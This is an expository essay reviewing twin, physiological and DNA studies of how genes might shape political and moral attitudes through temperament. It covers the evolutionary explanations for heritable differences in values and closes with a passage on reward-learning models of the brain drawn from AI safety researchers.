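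A better test would estimate the heritability of several hundred attitudes in a large twin sample and measure their reliability over a few weeks. Researchers could then check whether heritability, corrected for unreliability, predicts resistance to persuasion among attitudes that people find equally important and have thought about equally often.

If people do feel more uncomfortable about changing their more heritable attitudes, that would count against some of the indirect routes from genes to attitudes. If genes had affected a woman's view of immigration only by influencing how long she stayed in school, she would have no particular reason to feel uncomfortable about changing that view at 50. Persistent discomfort would suggest that something heritable in her still supports the attitude.

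It need not have anything to do with immigration, though. Attitudes to roller coasters had a heritability of .52 in the Canadian study, second only to abortion in the textbook's list. A person with a weak stomach may have a fast and nearly unshakeable opinion of roller coasters, but the genes involved would also give a weak stomach to someone who had never seen one.

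## Temperament and emotional sensitivity as the route from genes to values

Many researchers think that genes influence political and moral attitudes through temperament, meaning early-appearing and fairly stable differences in emotional reactivity, activity and self-control. On this view, people inherit tendencies to react with fear, disgust or sympathy, and their surroundings provide things to react to. These tendencies make some values more appealing than others, much as a tendency to motion sickness can make someone dislike fairground rides.

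### From genes to opinions on policy

Kevin Smith, John Alford, John Hibbing and two co-authors set out the best-known version of this idea in 2011. As Stevens explains in *On Biopolitics…* (2012), they describe a chain in which genes produce differences in the brain's chemical signalling systems, such as the dopamine system, and these differences affect how people process emotional information. Emotional processing then shapes people's personality and general values, which shape their preferences on problems that every large society faces, such as how to share resources, punish free-riders, deal with other groups and decide who gets status. Those preferences shape their opinions on particular policies. In this model, the environment influences every stage except the genes.

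Jonathan Haidt thinks evolution gives people a first draft of their moral intuitions, the quick feelings that something is right or wrong, and culture then revises it. Children might be ready to feel disgust at contamination, for example, while their society teaches them which foods are unclean. The first draft could explain political disagreement only if it differed from person to person. Twin studies can't detect a draft that everyone shares, just as they can't detect the genetic basis of having two arms, because they only analyze differences between people.

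If genes influence values through emotional sensitivity, sensitivity should be heritable and should correlate with attitudes. One twin's sensitivity should also predict the other twin's attitudes, and people whose sensitivity changes should tend to change their attitudes afterwards.

Personality and temperament are heritable. Sallis, Davey Smith and Munafò (2018), in *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, cite a meta-analysis of twin, family and adoption studies that put their heritability at about 40%, with twin studies giving higher estimates than family and adoption studies. Studies of measured DNA give lower estimates. For neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset, the estimate is about 10%, and it has hardly changed as samples have grown to nearly 450,000 people.

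The step from genes to particular brain chemicals has weaker support. In 2005, Alford and colleagues illustrated this step by citing a study of nearly 1,000 New Zealanders, in which one version of a gene that affects serotonin was associated with depression mainly among people who had lived through many stressful events. They suggested that genes might likewise affect how much a person's political attitudes depend on circumstances, so that some people think abortion is always wrong and others think it depends. But the serotonin result, like the DRD4 finding, came from a candidate-gene study, and Sallis and colleagues describe the evidence on serotonin and dopamine genes as inconsistent.

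The chain also has a problem near its other end. Smith and his co-authors designed a questionnaire to measure people's preferences on society's basic problems, which ought to be more stable than their opinions on current policies. *Revisiting Bedrock Values* tested this by surveying the same people more than once. Their answers were no more stable than those on other measures of ideology, and the changes came from measurement error and the environment.

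### Bodily reactions to threat

In 2008 Douglas Oxley and colleagues, including Smith, Alford and Hibbing, reported that people's political views vary with how strongly they react to threats. They showed 46 people in Nebraska frightening pictures, such as a spider on someone's face, and measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Those who reacted more strongly were more likely to favour defence spending and the death penalty, and less likely to favour foreign aid and gun control. The result seemed especially convincing because people can't easily control how much they sweat.

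In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues describe how they set out to build on the 2008 study in laboratories in Amsterdam and Philadelphia, adding threatening pictures of their own, such as a view down the barrel of a gun. They found no link, so they repeated the 2008 study with the original pictures. They tested 202 people in Philadelphia after publicly recording their plans in advance, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Replication study contradicts claim that conservatives have stronger physiological responses to threats* (2020). Again, conservatives did not react more strongly.

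With 46 people, a correlation has to reach about .29 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were .10, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in ten, and would then overestimate it roughly threefold. With 202 people, the threshold falls to about .14, and a study would detect a true correlation of .30 in 99% of cases. The replication is therefore strong evidence against a moderate link, although it could easily have missed a slight one.

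Self-reported fear gives a different result. The British Psychological Society describes another replication attempt, in Denmark and the United States, in which people's ratings of their reactions to threatening images did correlate with conservative beliefs, though the correlation was statistically significant only for social conservatism, not for economic views. Skin conductance may be a poor measure of fear, since excitement also raises it. But people might also describe their feelings to fit their values, in which case the ratings would not be independent evidence of temperament.

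In *Being of one mind*, Arceneaux, Bakker and Schumacher (2026) consider whether ideology depends on how well people's bodily responses match what they feel. If it does, measuring only the responses or only the feelings would not be enough.

The broader literature leans somewhat towards a link. Dong, Lucifora and colleagues (2025), in *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, screened 475 records and found 19 suitable studies, of which 11 supported the idea that conservatives are more sensitive to threat. They describe the association as modest and the physiological results as mixed. The count of 11 out of 19 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it gives a study of 46 people the same weight as one four times the size, and because positive results are generally easier to publish.

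Whether conservatives or liberals are more sensitive to a threat also depends on the kind of threat. PsyPost's *Yet another study disputes link between conservatism and negativity bias* describes an experiment with two laboratory games, in which conservatives were more cautious when the game was about survival and liberals were more cautious when they stood to lose money. In another study, conservatives worried more about violent conflict and liberals more about economic threats. *Political ideology and pandemic lifestyles* notes that American conservatives tended to feel less threatened than liberals did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

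This suggests that liberals and conservatives differ more in what frightens them than in how easily they are frightened. This is a problem for the temperament theory, because a tendency to worry about crime rather than poverty is already close to a political attitude. Explaining political attitudes by such worries therefore does little to show how genes affect them.

### Social fear and views of outsiders

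Family data support the theory better when the fear is more specific. In *Fear as a Disposition and an Emotional State*, Hatemi, McDermott and colleagues (2013) studied social fear in a large sample of twins, siblings, parents and children. The researchers used standardised clinical interviews, rather than pictures, to assess how prone each person was to fear, and then asked about immigration and racial segregation.

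People with more social fear were more opposed to immigration and more supportive of segregation. This link was mainly genetic, in that many of the same genetic differences were associated with both the fear and the attitudes. Brown University (2013) reports that even people with the mildest social phobia had substantially less favourable views of outsiders than people with none.

McDermott interprets fear as coming first and making people more conservative. The genetic overlap is compatible with that, but the same genes could also influence fear and attitudes separately. Education influenced views of outsiders as much as fear did, and it accounted for a substantial part of the relationship between parents' fear and their children's attitudes. If fearful parents tend to have children who leave school earlier, then schooling, rather than any fear the children inherited, explains some of the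 link.

Hatemi and colleagues write that who counts as unfamiliar may change with time, place and experience, and that an inherited disposition to fear is not permanent. They don't claim that genes specify a view of immigrants. A child who is wary of strangers but grows up next door to several immigrant families may feel no unease about immigrants.

### Disgust, empathy and callousness

Disgust seems a good candidate for a temperament with moral consequences, because it helps people avoid disease and also affects their reactions to sex and food. Smith, Oxley and colleagues (2011) measured people's involuntary bodily responses to disgusting images, including one of a man eating writhing worms. People who responded more strongly were more likely to call themselves conservative and, especially, to oppose gay marriage. This held even after the researchers controlled for how easily disgusted people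 thought they were.

A picture of worms has no obvious political content, so it is a fairer test than a picture of a gun. But several of the same researchers had used similar methods to produce the threat result, which did not hold up in a larger test. The disgust finding also needs a larger test before anyone relies much on it.

Even if the link between disgust and opposition to gay marriage holds up, it can explain only why some people are more opposed than others at a given time. American support for same-sex marriage more than doubled in a generation, and people are unlikely to have become that much less squeamish in general. Many probably stopped finding gay couples disgusting while remaining as easily disgusted by other things, such as worms.

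The main uncertainty about empathy is whether it shapes political ideology or results from it. *Political ideology and pandemic lifestyles* treats ideology as a cause of empathy, authoritarian beliefs and perceived threat, but acknowledges that its data, collected at a single time, would fit equally well if empathy came first and shaped ideology. A person might become a liberal because other people's suffering upsets them, or might learn from liberal friends to notice suffering more.

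General personality questionnaires can hide such relationships or exaggerate them. *Tell Me Who You Vote for* describes the links of openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness to politics as well established and probably underestimated, because many studies used crude measures. Agreeableness, for example, covers both compassion, which is more common among liberals, and politeness, which is more common among conservatives, so a single score can hide both differences. One widely used questionnaire, however, measures openness partly by asking about values, which inflates its correlation with political attitudes.

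Some twin studies of personality and politics have used the psychologist Hans Eysenck's psychoticism scale, which measures something close to callousness. Despite its name, the scale doesn't diagnose psychosis. High scorers tend to be tough-minded, impulsive and fond of risk. Research on this trait and politics shows both what twin data can add and how easily an explanation can be wrong.

### How twins can show whether temperament causes an attitude

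When temperament causes an attitude, researchers say it mediates the influence of genes on that attitude. To test for mediation, they correlate one twin's temperament with the other twin's attitude.

Suppose fearfulness correlates at .50 between identical twins and .25 between fraternal twins, and opposition to immigration correlates at .60 and .40. Within the same person, the two correlate at .30. The table shows the correlation between one twin's fearfulness and the other's opposition to immigration under three explanations.

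| Explanation | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear causes the attitude | .30 × .50 = .15 | .30 × .25 = .075 |
| The attitude causes fear | .30 × .60 = .18 | .30 × .40 = .12 |
| The same genes influence both separately | .30 | .15 |

If fearfulness causes opposition to immigration, it should do so whether it comes from genes or experience. An identical twin who becomes more fearful after a mugging should also become more opposed to immigration than the other twin. But if fearfulness and opposition to immigration are related only because the same genes influence both, the more fearful twin should be no more opposed than the other. Your identical twin's fearfulness would then predict your attitude as well as your own fearfulness does.

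The direction of causation is much harder to establish. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of correlations like these is roughly .02 to .03, about as large as the difference between .15 and .18. Data from fraternal twins help somewhat, but only because the family environment partly shapes the attitude in this example and does not shape the fear. If both traits had the same pattern of twin correlations, the two directions would be indistinguishable.

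Measurement error in temperament scores can make a real causal effect look like mere genetic overlap. Suppose fearfulness causes the attitude, but 30% of the variance in fearfulness scores is random error. Lasting fearfulness then correlates at about .71 between identical twins, not .50, and the correlation between one twin's score and the other's attitude rises from .15 to about .21, closer to the .30 expected if genes influenced fearfulness and the attitude separately.

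### Personality and politics with the signs reversed

In *Correlation not Causation* (2012), Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Peter Hatemi applied tests of this kind to American and Australian twins. They concluded that personality and political attitudes correlate because the same genes influence both, and that neither causes the other. This contradicts the step in Smith's chain in which personality shapes political preferences.

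The paper also contained a serious mistake. Retraction Watch reports that an incorrect codebook had reversed the meaning of the attitude scores. The paper therefore described people high in psychoticism as more conservative, when they were more liberal. It also described people high in neuroticism, and people who tend to give socially desirable answers, as more liberal, when both were more conservative. Steven Ludeke, then a graduate student, noticed the error because the results contradicted other work he had just read.

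Four papers needed correcting, including the ten-year study *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*. Hatemi and Verhulst state in their *Correction* (2015) that higher scores on that study's attitude scales meant more liberal positions.

Hatemi argued that the mistake did not affect the conclusions, because the papers were about the size and source of the correlations, not their direction. That is correct for the twin test, because reversing the attitude scale turns .30 and .15 into −.30 and −.15 and leaves the comparison between them unchanged.

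The mistake matters more for the temperament theory. The 2012 paper had predicted that tough-minded, authoritarian people would favour militarism and social conservatism, and the reversed data matched that prediction. Ludeke noted that these correlations were among the largest ever reported between personality and politics, and that other researchers cited them often. The idea that callous people tend to be conservative seemed as natural as the opposite finding did later, so plausibility is poor evidence for either.

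The statistician Andrew Gelman had a more basic objection. He told Retraction Watch that the causal analysis made no sense to him, and he questioned why the paper considered only correlations above .2 in both sexes. So the paper does not securely refute the view that personality influences politics.

The ten-year study is better evidence, since it followed people over time. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* argues that if personality caused attitudes, personality should be more stable than attitudes, the correlation between them should grow over the years, and changes in one should accompany changes in the other. Personality was not more stable, the correlation shrank, and the changes were at best trivially related.

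Hatemi and Verhulst suggest that some unobserved trait influences both personality and attitudes. That trait could be temperament. An anxious child might become both a neurotic adult and a supporter of strict policing without the neuroticism affecting their politics. This would reconcile the temperament theory with the twin results, but the theory would then depend on a trait that nobody in these studies had measured.

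### What twin studies of moral foundations can test

Smith and his co-authors tested Haidt's theory in a similar way in a 2017 twin study. They reasoned that if innate intuitions underlie ideology, people's moral foundations should be stable and heritable, and changes in them should predict later changes in political views. They found that people's scores varied a good deal over time and that these changes did little to account for changes in politics. They also found little sign of heritability.

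Measurement error would produce all three results, so Haidt's complaint about the first wave of the survey matters. A careless answer looks like a change in moral outlook, and that apparent change won't predict anything. Zakharin and Bates reduced this problem by estimating the heritability of what the foundations have in common, which removes much of the error in each. Their estimates were 49% for concerns about protecting individuals and 66% for concerns about binding groups together. They also found genetic influences specific to care, fairness and purity, but not to loyalty or authority.

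Their results are good evidence that moral foundations are at least partly heritable, but they don't show that the foundations are innate, because views on the Moral Majority were heritable too. A heritability of zero wouldn't have shown that the foundations were learned either, since twin studies can't detect an intuition that everybody shares.

The most informative part of the 2017 study is therefore its test of whether changes in moral foundations come before changes in politics. With better questionnaires, that test could distinguish intuitions that shape people's ideology from those they adopt along with their party.

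### How many temperaments it would take

Suppose that a temperament has a heritability of .5 and correlates at .3 with an attitude, and that the only reason for this correlation is that the temperament causes the attitude. The temperament then explains .3², or 9%, of the variation in the attitude. Half of the variation in temperament is genetic, so its contribution to the attitude's heritability is:

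.3² × .5 = .045

If a temperamental trait has a heritability of .5 and correlates .3 with an attitude, genetic influence through that trait would account for about .045 of the variance in the attitude (.3² × .5). That is about a ninth of the total if the attitude's heritability is .40. A correlation of .3 is high for some of these traits. For bodily reactions to threat, a near-zero result in a sample of 202 people makes a correlation much above .14 unlikely. With a correlation of .14, the genetic contribution through this trait would be only about .01 of the variance (.14² × .5).

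Nine unrelated temperaments, each correlated at .3 with the attitude, would account for its full heritability of .40. But together they would explain 81% of the variation in the attitude, so a person's nine scores would predict their answer with a correlation of .9. In the research on personality and politics, personality predicts attitudes far less accurately.

Allowing for measurement error makes the idea more plausible. If the questionnaires for temperament and attitude each have a reliability of .7, the true relationship is stronger than the measured one, and the contribution roughly doubles:

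.045 ÷ (.7 × .7) = .092

Four or five unrelated temperaments could then account for the .40, though they would still have to explain more than half of the variation in people's answers.

Real temperaments are related, however. People who scare easily may also be easily disgusted, in which case the correlation between fear and an attitude already includes some of the effect of disgust. If four temperaments depended on exactly the same genes but on different experiences, they would contribute about .12 before correction for error, rather than the .18 expected from four unrelated ones. Adding more temperaments that depend on those genes would never raise the total above .18.

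Genes contribute more if they influence temperament and attitude separately. If shared genes produce the whole correlation of .3, the genes associated with the temperament account for .3² ÷ .5, or .18, of the variation in the attitude. That is four times as much as when the temperament causes the attitude. The twin findings on social fear and on personality both suggest substantial genetic overlap, which helps to explain the size of the heritabilities. But the findings don't show what the shared genes do. These genes might affect intelligence, or even physical strength, which some researchers have linked to men's political attitudes.

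A few temperamental traits could therefore account for perhaps a quarter or a third of the heritability of political attitudes. Temperament could account for nearly all of it only if it correlated much more strongly with those attitudes than researchers have found.

### Conservatism as a defence against threat

Some psychologists think ideology affects emotional reactions as well as being affected by them. In this view, conservatism protects people from anxiety by reassuring them that the world is orderly. *Political Orientation as Psychological Defense or Basic Disposition?* tested this by exposing some participants to an economic threat and then measuring their reactions to unpleasant stimuli.

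After the threat, more conservative participants reacted more strongly. Without it, they seemed to react less strongly than liberals, although this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers propose that conservatives are usually calmer because their worldview protects them, but become more sensitive when something threatens the order they rely on. They acknowledge that this first study was not robust on its own, and their larger second study partly reanalysed data they had already published.

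If they are right, the correlation between sensitivity and conservatism could be positive, negative or zero, depending on what was in the news when people were tested. That would explain the mixed results on threat, but a theory that allows for every result needs more precise predictions. The twin data give the theory some support, because political attitudes were at least as stable as personality over ten years, which is easier to explain if personality is not what keeps them stable.

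Comparisons between countries give more support to the idea that temperament shapes values. *Tell Me Who You Vote for* reports that people with less open personalities tend to be culturally conservative in many societies, while the link between personality and economic views varies by country. In some countries, particularly formerly communist ones, cultural conservatives often favour state control of the economy. This is roughly what we would expect if temperament, perhaps acting through the brain's reward function, inclined people towards the familiar. People who grew up with a large welfare state could then be inclined to defend it.

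## Why natural selection has left heritable differences in values

Natural selection tends to remove the genetic differences it acts on. If each copy of a gene variant raised the number of children a person has by 1%, the variant would spread from 1% of a population's copies of the gene to 99% in about 920 generations, or roughly 25,000 years. Nearly everyone would then carry it, and it would contribute almost nothing to heritability.

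Temperament and values presumably affected whom our ancestors married, helped and fought, and our species is old enough that selection has had plenty of time to act on them. Yet twin studies find that people differ in temperament and values for genetic reasons.

### The argument from sexual reproduction

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that genes make people differ in the mind's settings but hardly at all in its design. They start from the fact that a complex adaptation, such as the eye, has many parts that must fit together and takes hundreds or thousands of genes to build.

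Sexual reproduction keeps breaking up combinations of genes, because each parent passes on a random half. Suppose a mental mechanism needs particular variants of 20 genes, and one parent has a single copy of each variant while the other has none. If the genes are far enough apart to be inherited independently, a child has a (½)^20 chance of getting all 20 variants, or about one in a million.

A mechanism like this can be reliable only if nearly everybody has the right variants. The table shows how many people would have a working mechanism if the chances at each gene were independent.

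| Share of people with the right version of each gene | Mechanism needs 20 genes | Mechanism needs 100 genes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | one in a million | practically nobody |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Tooby and Cosmides conclude that the genes behind complex adaptations must be almost universal. This holds even for sex differences, since men carry nearly all the genes that build a womb. A gene on the Y chromosome switches development onto one path or the other, as the temperature of the egg does in alligators. Very different designs can exist within a species if every member carries the instructions for all of them.

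Differences of degree persist even though sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. Stomachs vary in size and acidity but have the same layout. Similarly, everyone might have a mechanism that controls aggression, but some people might have a lower threshold for becoming aggressive. Many genetic variants could each shift this threshold slightly, whatever other variants a person has. Two people with the same mechanism for learning to fear snakes could also have such different thresholds that only one develops a phobia.

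Tooby and Cosmides attribute many of these small differences to parasites. Bacteria and viruses evolve quickly and adapt to the most common proteins in their hosts, so people with rare proteins are harder to infect, and selection preserves the variety. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone, where termites from the wooden house can't infest the other two. The proteins in the brain vary too, and small differences in temperament could be a side effect of this variety.

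This argument is compatible with substantial genetic influence on politics. Thousands of variants could each move people slightly to the left or right, and recombination would not prevent this. But liberals and conservatives are very unlikely to have separate sets of genes for two complex value systems. Assortative mating can bring some of the relevant variants together, but not reliably enough to build a complex mechanism.

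There are exceptions in other species. In the ruff, a wading bird, a reversed stretch of chromosome causes about a hundred genes to be inherited together, and males that inherit it look and court differently from other males. Nothing comparable is known to divide people into personality types.

### Values that selection has made universal

Tooby and Cosmides advise anyone looking for complex adaptations to study features that are "inherited, but not heritable", such as having two legs. They expect heritable differences to be smallest in the traits that mattered most for survival and reproduction. People vary more in their taste in hats and their beliefs about gods than in their desire to keep breathing, their attraction to sex or their wish to avoid pain.

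If genes specify the content of any values, concern for one's own children is a strong candidate, because parents without it would have left few descendants. Selection would have removed most of the genetic variation in such values, so they would be among the least heritable, and twin studies would probably miss them.

The reverse inference is unsafe, since native language has a heritability of zero too.

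A universal mechanism could also produce different values in different places. Tooby and Cosmides contrast a child in a Yanomamo village in the Amazon, who can expect frequent violence, with a child in a much more peaceful band of San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. If violence in childhood lowers the threshold for aggression, two people with identical genes could grow up with opposite views about fighting. The genome would specify how childhood experience shapes values, rather than the values themselves. A twin study within either community would not detect this rule, because all the children grow up with similar levels of violence.

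Tooby and Cosmides think that even imitation depends on innate rules. A girl who learns how women behave by copying her mother must have some way of choosing her mother over her father as a model. That seems right, but the rule need not be about gender, since she might repeat whatever earns her approval.

### Neutral variation and new mutations

*The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (2007), by Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller, compares three explanations for heritable differences: selective neutrality, mutation-selection balance and balancing selection.

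Under neutrality, the variants have no effect on reproduction, so only chance removes them. Suppose that scores for some trait have an environmental variance of 60, and that mutation adds .06 to the genetic variance in each generation. That is a thousandth of the environmental variance, roughly what biologists have measured for many traits in laboratory animals. In a population with N breeding members, chance removes a fraction 1 ÷ 2N of the genetic variance per generation. Geneticists often put N at about 10,000 for most of human history. Gains and losses then balance when:

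genetic variance = .06 × 20,000 = 1,200

heritability = 1,200 ÷ 1,260 = .95

Human values are much less heritable than that, which suggests that selection has removed some of the variation. The calculation is only rough, however, because its inputs are imprecise and a population takes a very long time to reach this balance.

Mutation-selection balance adds that selection. Each generation, mutation supplies new variance and selection removes a fraction s of what is there. The two are equal when:

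genetic variance = new mutational variance ÷ s

If selection removes only 0.15% of the genetic variance per generation (s = .0015), the genetic variance is .06 ÷ .0015 = 40, and heritability is 40 ÷ 100, or .40, which is typical. If selection is ten times as strong, the genetic variance falls to 4 and heritability to about .06.

Selection can act on values indirectly. A mutation that slightly disturbs brain development might make someone more fearful, less healthy and a little more opposed to immigration, and selection could remove it because of its effect on health. Penke and his co-authors thought mutation-selection balance explained differences in intelligence well, but favoured balancing selection as the explanation for differences in personality.

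### Strategies that pay when they are rare

Balancing selection keeps several variants in a population because none of them is best in all circumstances. In one form, how well a variant does depends on how common it is. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a moth that can be brown or green. Birds learn to look for the more common colour, so moths of the rarer colour survive better until that colour becomes common.

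The same can happen with behaviour. In a standard model from game theory, two individuals compete for something worth 4 points. "Hawks" fight until they win or get hurt, and an injury costs 10 points. "Doves" retreat from hawks and share with other doves. Two hawks average (4 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3 points each. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 2 each. If p is the share of hawks:

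average for a hawk = −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p

average for a dove = 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

| Share of hawks | Average for a hawk | Average for a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | −0.9 | 0.6 |

Hawks do better when they are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at 40% hawks. If hawkishness is genetic, both variants persist.

But the population would be equally stable if everyone had the same genes and fought in 40% of disputes. Tooby and Cosmides argue that it is usually better to choose a strategy to fit the situation, since a genetic switch commits a person to one strategy at conception, however badly it suits their surroundings. Frequency dependence therefore explains differences in behavior more easily than it explains why those differences are heritable.

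Another form of balancing selection relies on trade-offs. In *An evolutionary approach to the extraversion continuum* (2005), Nettle proposed that extraverts are more successful at finding mates but take more physical risks or put less effort into parenting. Among the British adults he surveyed, extraverts had had more sexual partners and were more likely to have been hospitalized for an accident or illness. He later extended the idea to the other four main personality traits. Neuroticism, for instance, might make people more vigilant but also more stressed, and openness might make them more creative but also more prone to strange beliefs.

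A trade-off preserves variation only if the best level of a trait differs between places, times or social roles. If a moderate level of extraversion were always best, selection would gradually remove the variants that make people more or less extraverted than that.

There is some evidence that selection favors different personalities in different circumstances. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, cite a study of a small subsistence society in which the link between personality and reproductive success depended on people's sex and on local conditions. They also cite American data in which people who were more extraverted, more open and less neurotic had larger families. Selection would push everyone in the same direction only if that pattern held everywhere.

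### What DNA studies have found

The explanations predict different patterns in DNA. Balancing selection should keep variants common, whereas selection against harmful mutations should keep most of them rare. Harmful variants also tend to be recessive, so they have their full effect only in people with two copies.

Recessive variants matter more when a person's parents are related. Suppose 3.2% of the copies of some gene are a harmful recessive variant. About 0.1% of people will have two copies, compared with about 0.29% of the children of first cousins. More distant relationships between parents have a similar but smaller effect. Researchers can detect these relationships by looking for long stretches of DNA in which a person's two chromosomes match.

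Karin Verweij and her colleagues tested both predictions in *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* (2012), using DNA from more than 8,000 people. Common variants explained an average of 7.2% of the variation in personality, compared with the roughly 30% attributed to genes in family studies. People whose parents were more closely related had less socially desirable scores on three of the four personality dimensions. The team concluded that the results were consistent with mutation-selection balance.

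The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because unequal environments or interactions may have inflated the family estimates, which would leave less missing heritability for rare variants to explain. Common variants also matter more for some traits. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits based on common genetic variants*, estimated that they explain 15% of the variance in neuroticism and 21% in openness, although with 5,011 people both estimates were imprecise.

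Larger studies have since found many common variants that each have a very small effect on personality. Sallis and colleagues cite a study that linked 136 variants to neuroticism. These findings count against the idea that selection has kept a few common variants with large effects in balance, because such variants would have been the easiest to find.

Social differences can easily be mistaken for effects of having related parents. Verweij, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), in *The Association of Genotype-Based Inbreeding Coefficient...*, studied about 5,400 people from northern Finland. Those with more closely related parents did worse on eight of 18 traits, including height and income, but stricter controls for ancestry reduced that number to five. The correlation between parental relatedness and income shrank from −.083 to −.033. The researchers warn that such controls can also remove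 real effects.

The problem is worse for values. If devout families marry within a small congregation, their children will have more closely related parents and a more traditional upbringing. The children's values could then correlate with their DNA even if the DNA had no effect on those values.

Fieder and Huber repeated the test with about 7,800 people who had graduated from Wisconsin high schools in 1957 or had a sibling who did. People with more matching DNA were less open. They were also less agreeable and less conscientious, but those results were less consistent. The effects were tiny. A difference of one standard deviation in matching DNA went with a difference of .042 standard deviations in openness, which amounts to about 0.2% of the variation.

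Fieder and Huber suggest that low openness may once have protected people against infection and hostile outsiders. That would explain why selection hasn't removed it, but data from twentieth-century Wisconsin can't test the idea.

The DNA evidence up to 2026 seems to fit best with thousands of variants under weak selection, which mutation keeps replenishing. It doesn't rule out balancing selection on a whole trait, because the effect of that selection on any one of thousands of variants would be almost undetectable. *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited* (Penke and Jokela, 2016) favours balancing selection for most personality traits, partly because selection doesn't seem to push them consistently in one direction.

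All these tests concern personality, and their results apply only loosely to values. If openness correlates at .3 with some political attitude and causes it, the effect Fieder and Huber found would shift that attitude by about .013 standard deviations. Attitudes in the Virginia families also showed little sign of the genetic dominance that recessive variants produce.

Natural selection has not had time to act on opinions about recent issues, such as busing or a new vaccine, so their heritability must be a side effect of variants that influence other things. Mutation-selection balance can explain why those variants exist, whatever opinions they affect. Balancing selection plausibly explains variation only in much older and more general traits, such as readiness to defer to a leader.

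### Behaviour that adjusts to the body

Heritable differences can also arise when everyone has the same mental mechanism. If everyone follows the rule "be aggressive when aggression is likely to work", strong people will be aggressive more often than weak people. If strength is heritable, aggressiveness will be too, even though no genetic differences affect the rule. Tooby and Cosmides call this reactive heritability.

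If strength has a heritability of .6 and correlates at .5 with aggressiveness, this route would give aggressiveness a heritability of .5² × .6 = .15. Lewis (2015) argues that personality theorists have neglected universal mechanisms that respond to a person's condition in this way.

Aaron Lukaszewski and James Roney applied the idea to extraversion in 2011. Approaching strangers and competing for attention should benefit attractive or strong people more than others, and several studies have found that such people are more extraverted. But this correlation alone doesn't show that attractiveness or strength accounts for much of the heritability of extraversion.

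Haysom, Mitchem and colleagues (2015) tested this with 1,659 twins and siblings in *A test of the facultative calibration/reactive heritability model of extraversion*. Extraversion correlated with facial attractiveness at .11 in men and .18 in women, but genetic differences in attractiveness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in extraversion among men and 0.5% among women. The results for intelligence, height and body mass didn't fit the theory's predictions. The study didn't include strength, so it doesn't settle that part of the theory, but attractiveness probably doesn't explain much of extraversion's heritability.

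The best-known application to political values is *The Ancestral Logic of Politics* (2013), in which Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reasoned that strong men in small ancestral groups could press their own interests harder. In Argentina, Denmark and the United States, they found that stronger men were more opposed to redistributing wealth if they were richer and more in favour of it if they were poorer. Strength doesn't affect what a voter gains from a tax in a modern democracy, so the researchers saw this pattern as a leftover from life in small groups.

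Other researchers found mixed evidence of a link between strength and support for inequality. In 2019 Petersen and Lasse Laustsen analysed 12 samples from several countries and found that stronger men were generally more supportive of inequality, though not on every measure. They found no such link in women. This supports a connection between strength and politics, but the pattern differs from that in the 2013 study, where strength moved poor men towards equality. The link in men may also arise because those who like hierarchy are keener on lifting weights.

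If the 2013 pattern is real, the same genes for muscle would move a rich man to the political right and a poor man to the left, much as the genetic index for cognitive performance did among Swedish twins. A twin study would again count this as genetic influence, even though the genes would directly affect only muscle and the rule connecting muscle to politics would have a heritability of zero.

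## Hardwired reward and learned values in the brain

Strong men could come to press their own interests harder than weak men do in two ways. The genome might build into every brain a rule to press harder if you are strong, or it might only make winning feel good, so that strong boys learn that pressing their interests works. Since 2022, AI safety researchers and an evolutionary psychologist have argued over which kind of explanation fits human values in general.

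In one model, the genome builds a reward function and the large-scale layout of the brain, while learning fills in concepts and goals. The model's main critic thinks this leaves too little to evolution, and cites the heritability of values as evidence.

### A brain in two parts

The model relies on reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries things, gets a score for each and gradually does more of what scored well. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, applies this to the brain. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that supplies the goals and rewards. He estimates that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

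Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026) compares the parts of the brain that learn to a memory. A newborn's memory may work perfectly, but it is useless until something is stored in it. Byrnes thinks the cortex likewise starts out producing signals that help the animal no more often than random signals would.

Genes still determine how connections in the cortex change with experience, which regions connect to which, and how fast each region learns at each age. Some behaviour is also inborn. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run away.

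Learning can even produce behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with the ability to recognise a good song but not to sing one. It tries out sounds until it hears itself get the song right. Every bird of the species ends up with much the same song, although each had to learn it.

Some recent support comes from atlases of mouse brain cells, which Chen and Macosko (2026) review in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but they largely repeat the same cell types. Deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types. Chen and Macosko suggest that a general learning system can grow by copying one design, while each inborn drive needs its own specialized circuits.

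On this account, the reward function is complex, covering itch, nausea and bitter tastes as well as loneliness, embarrassment, compassion and curiosity. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch or the experience of social isolation. However, cell types are only indirect evidence about the cortex, because a few kinds of cell could in principle form many different specialised circuits.

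### Why the genome may be unable to point at death

In 2022 Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, based a theory of values on this account. They hoped that knowing how people acquire values would help researchers give values to AI systems.

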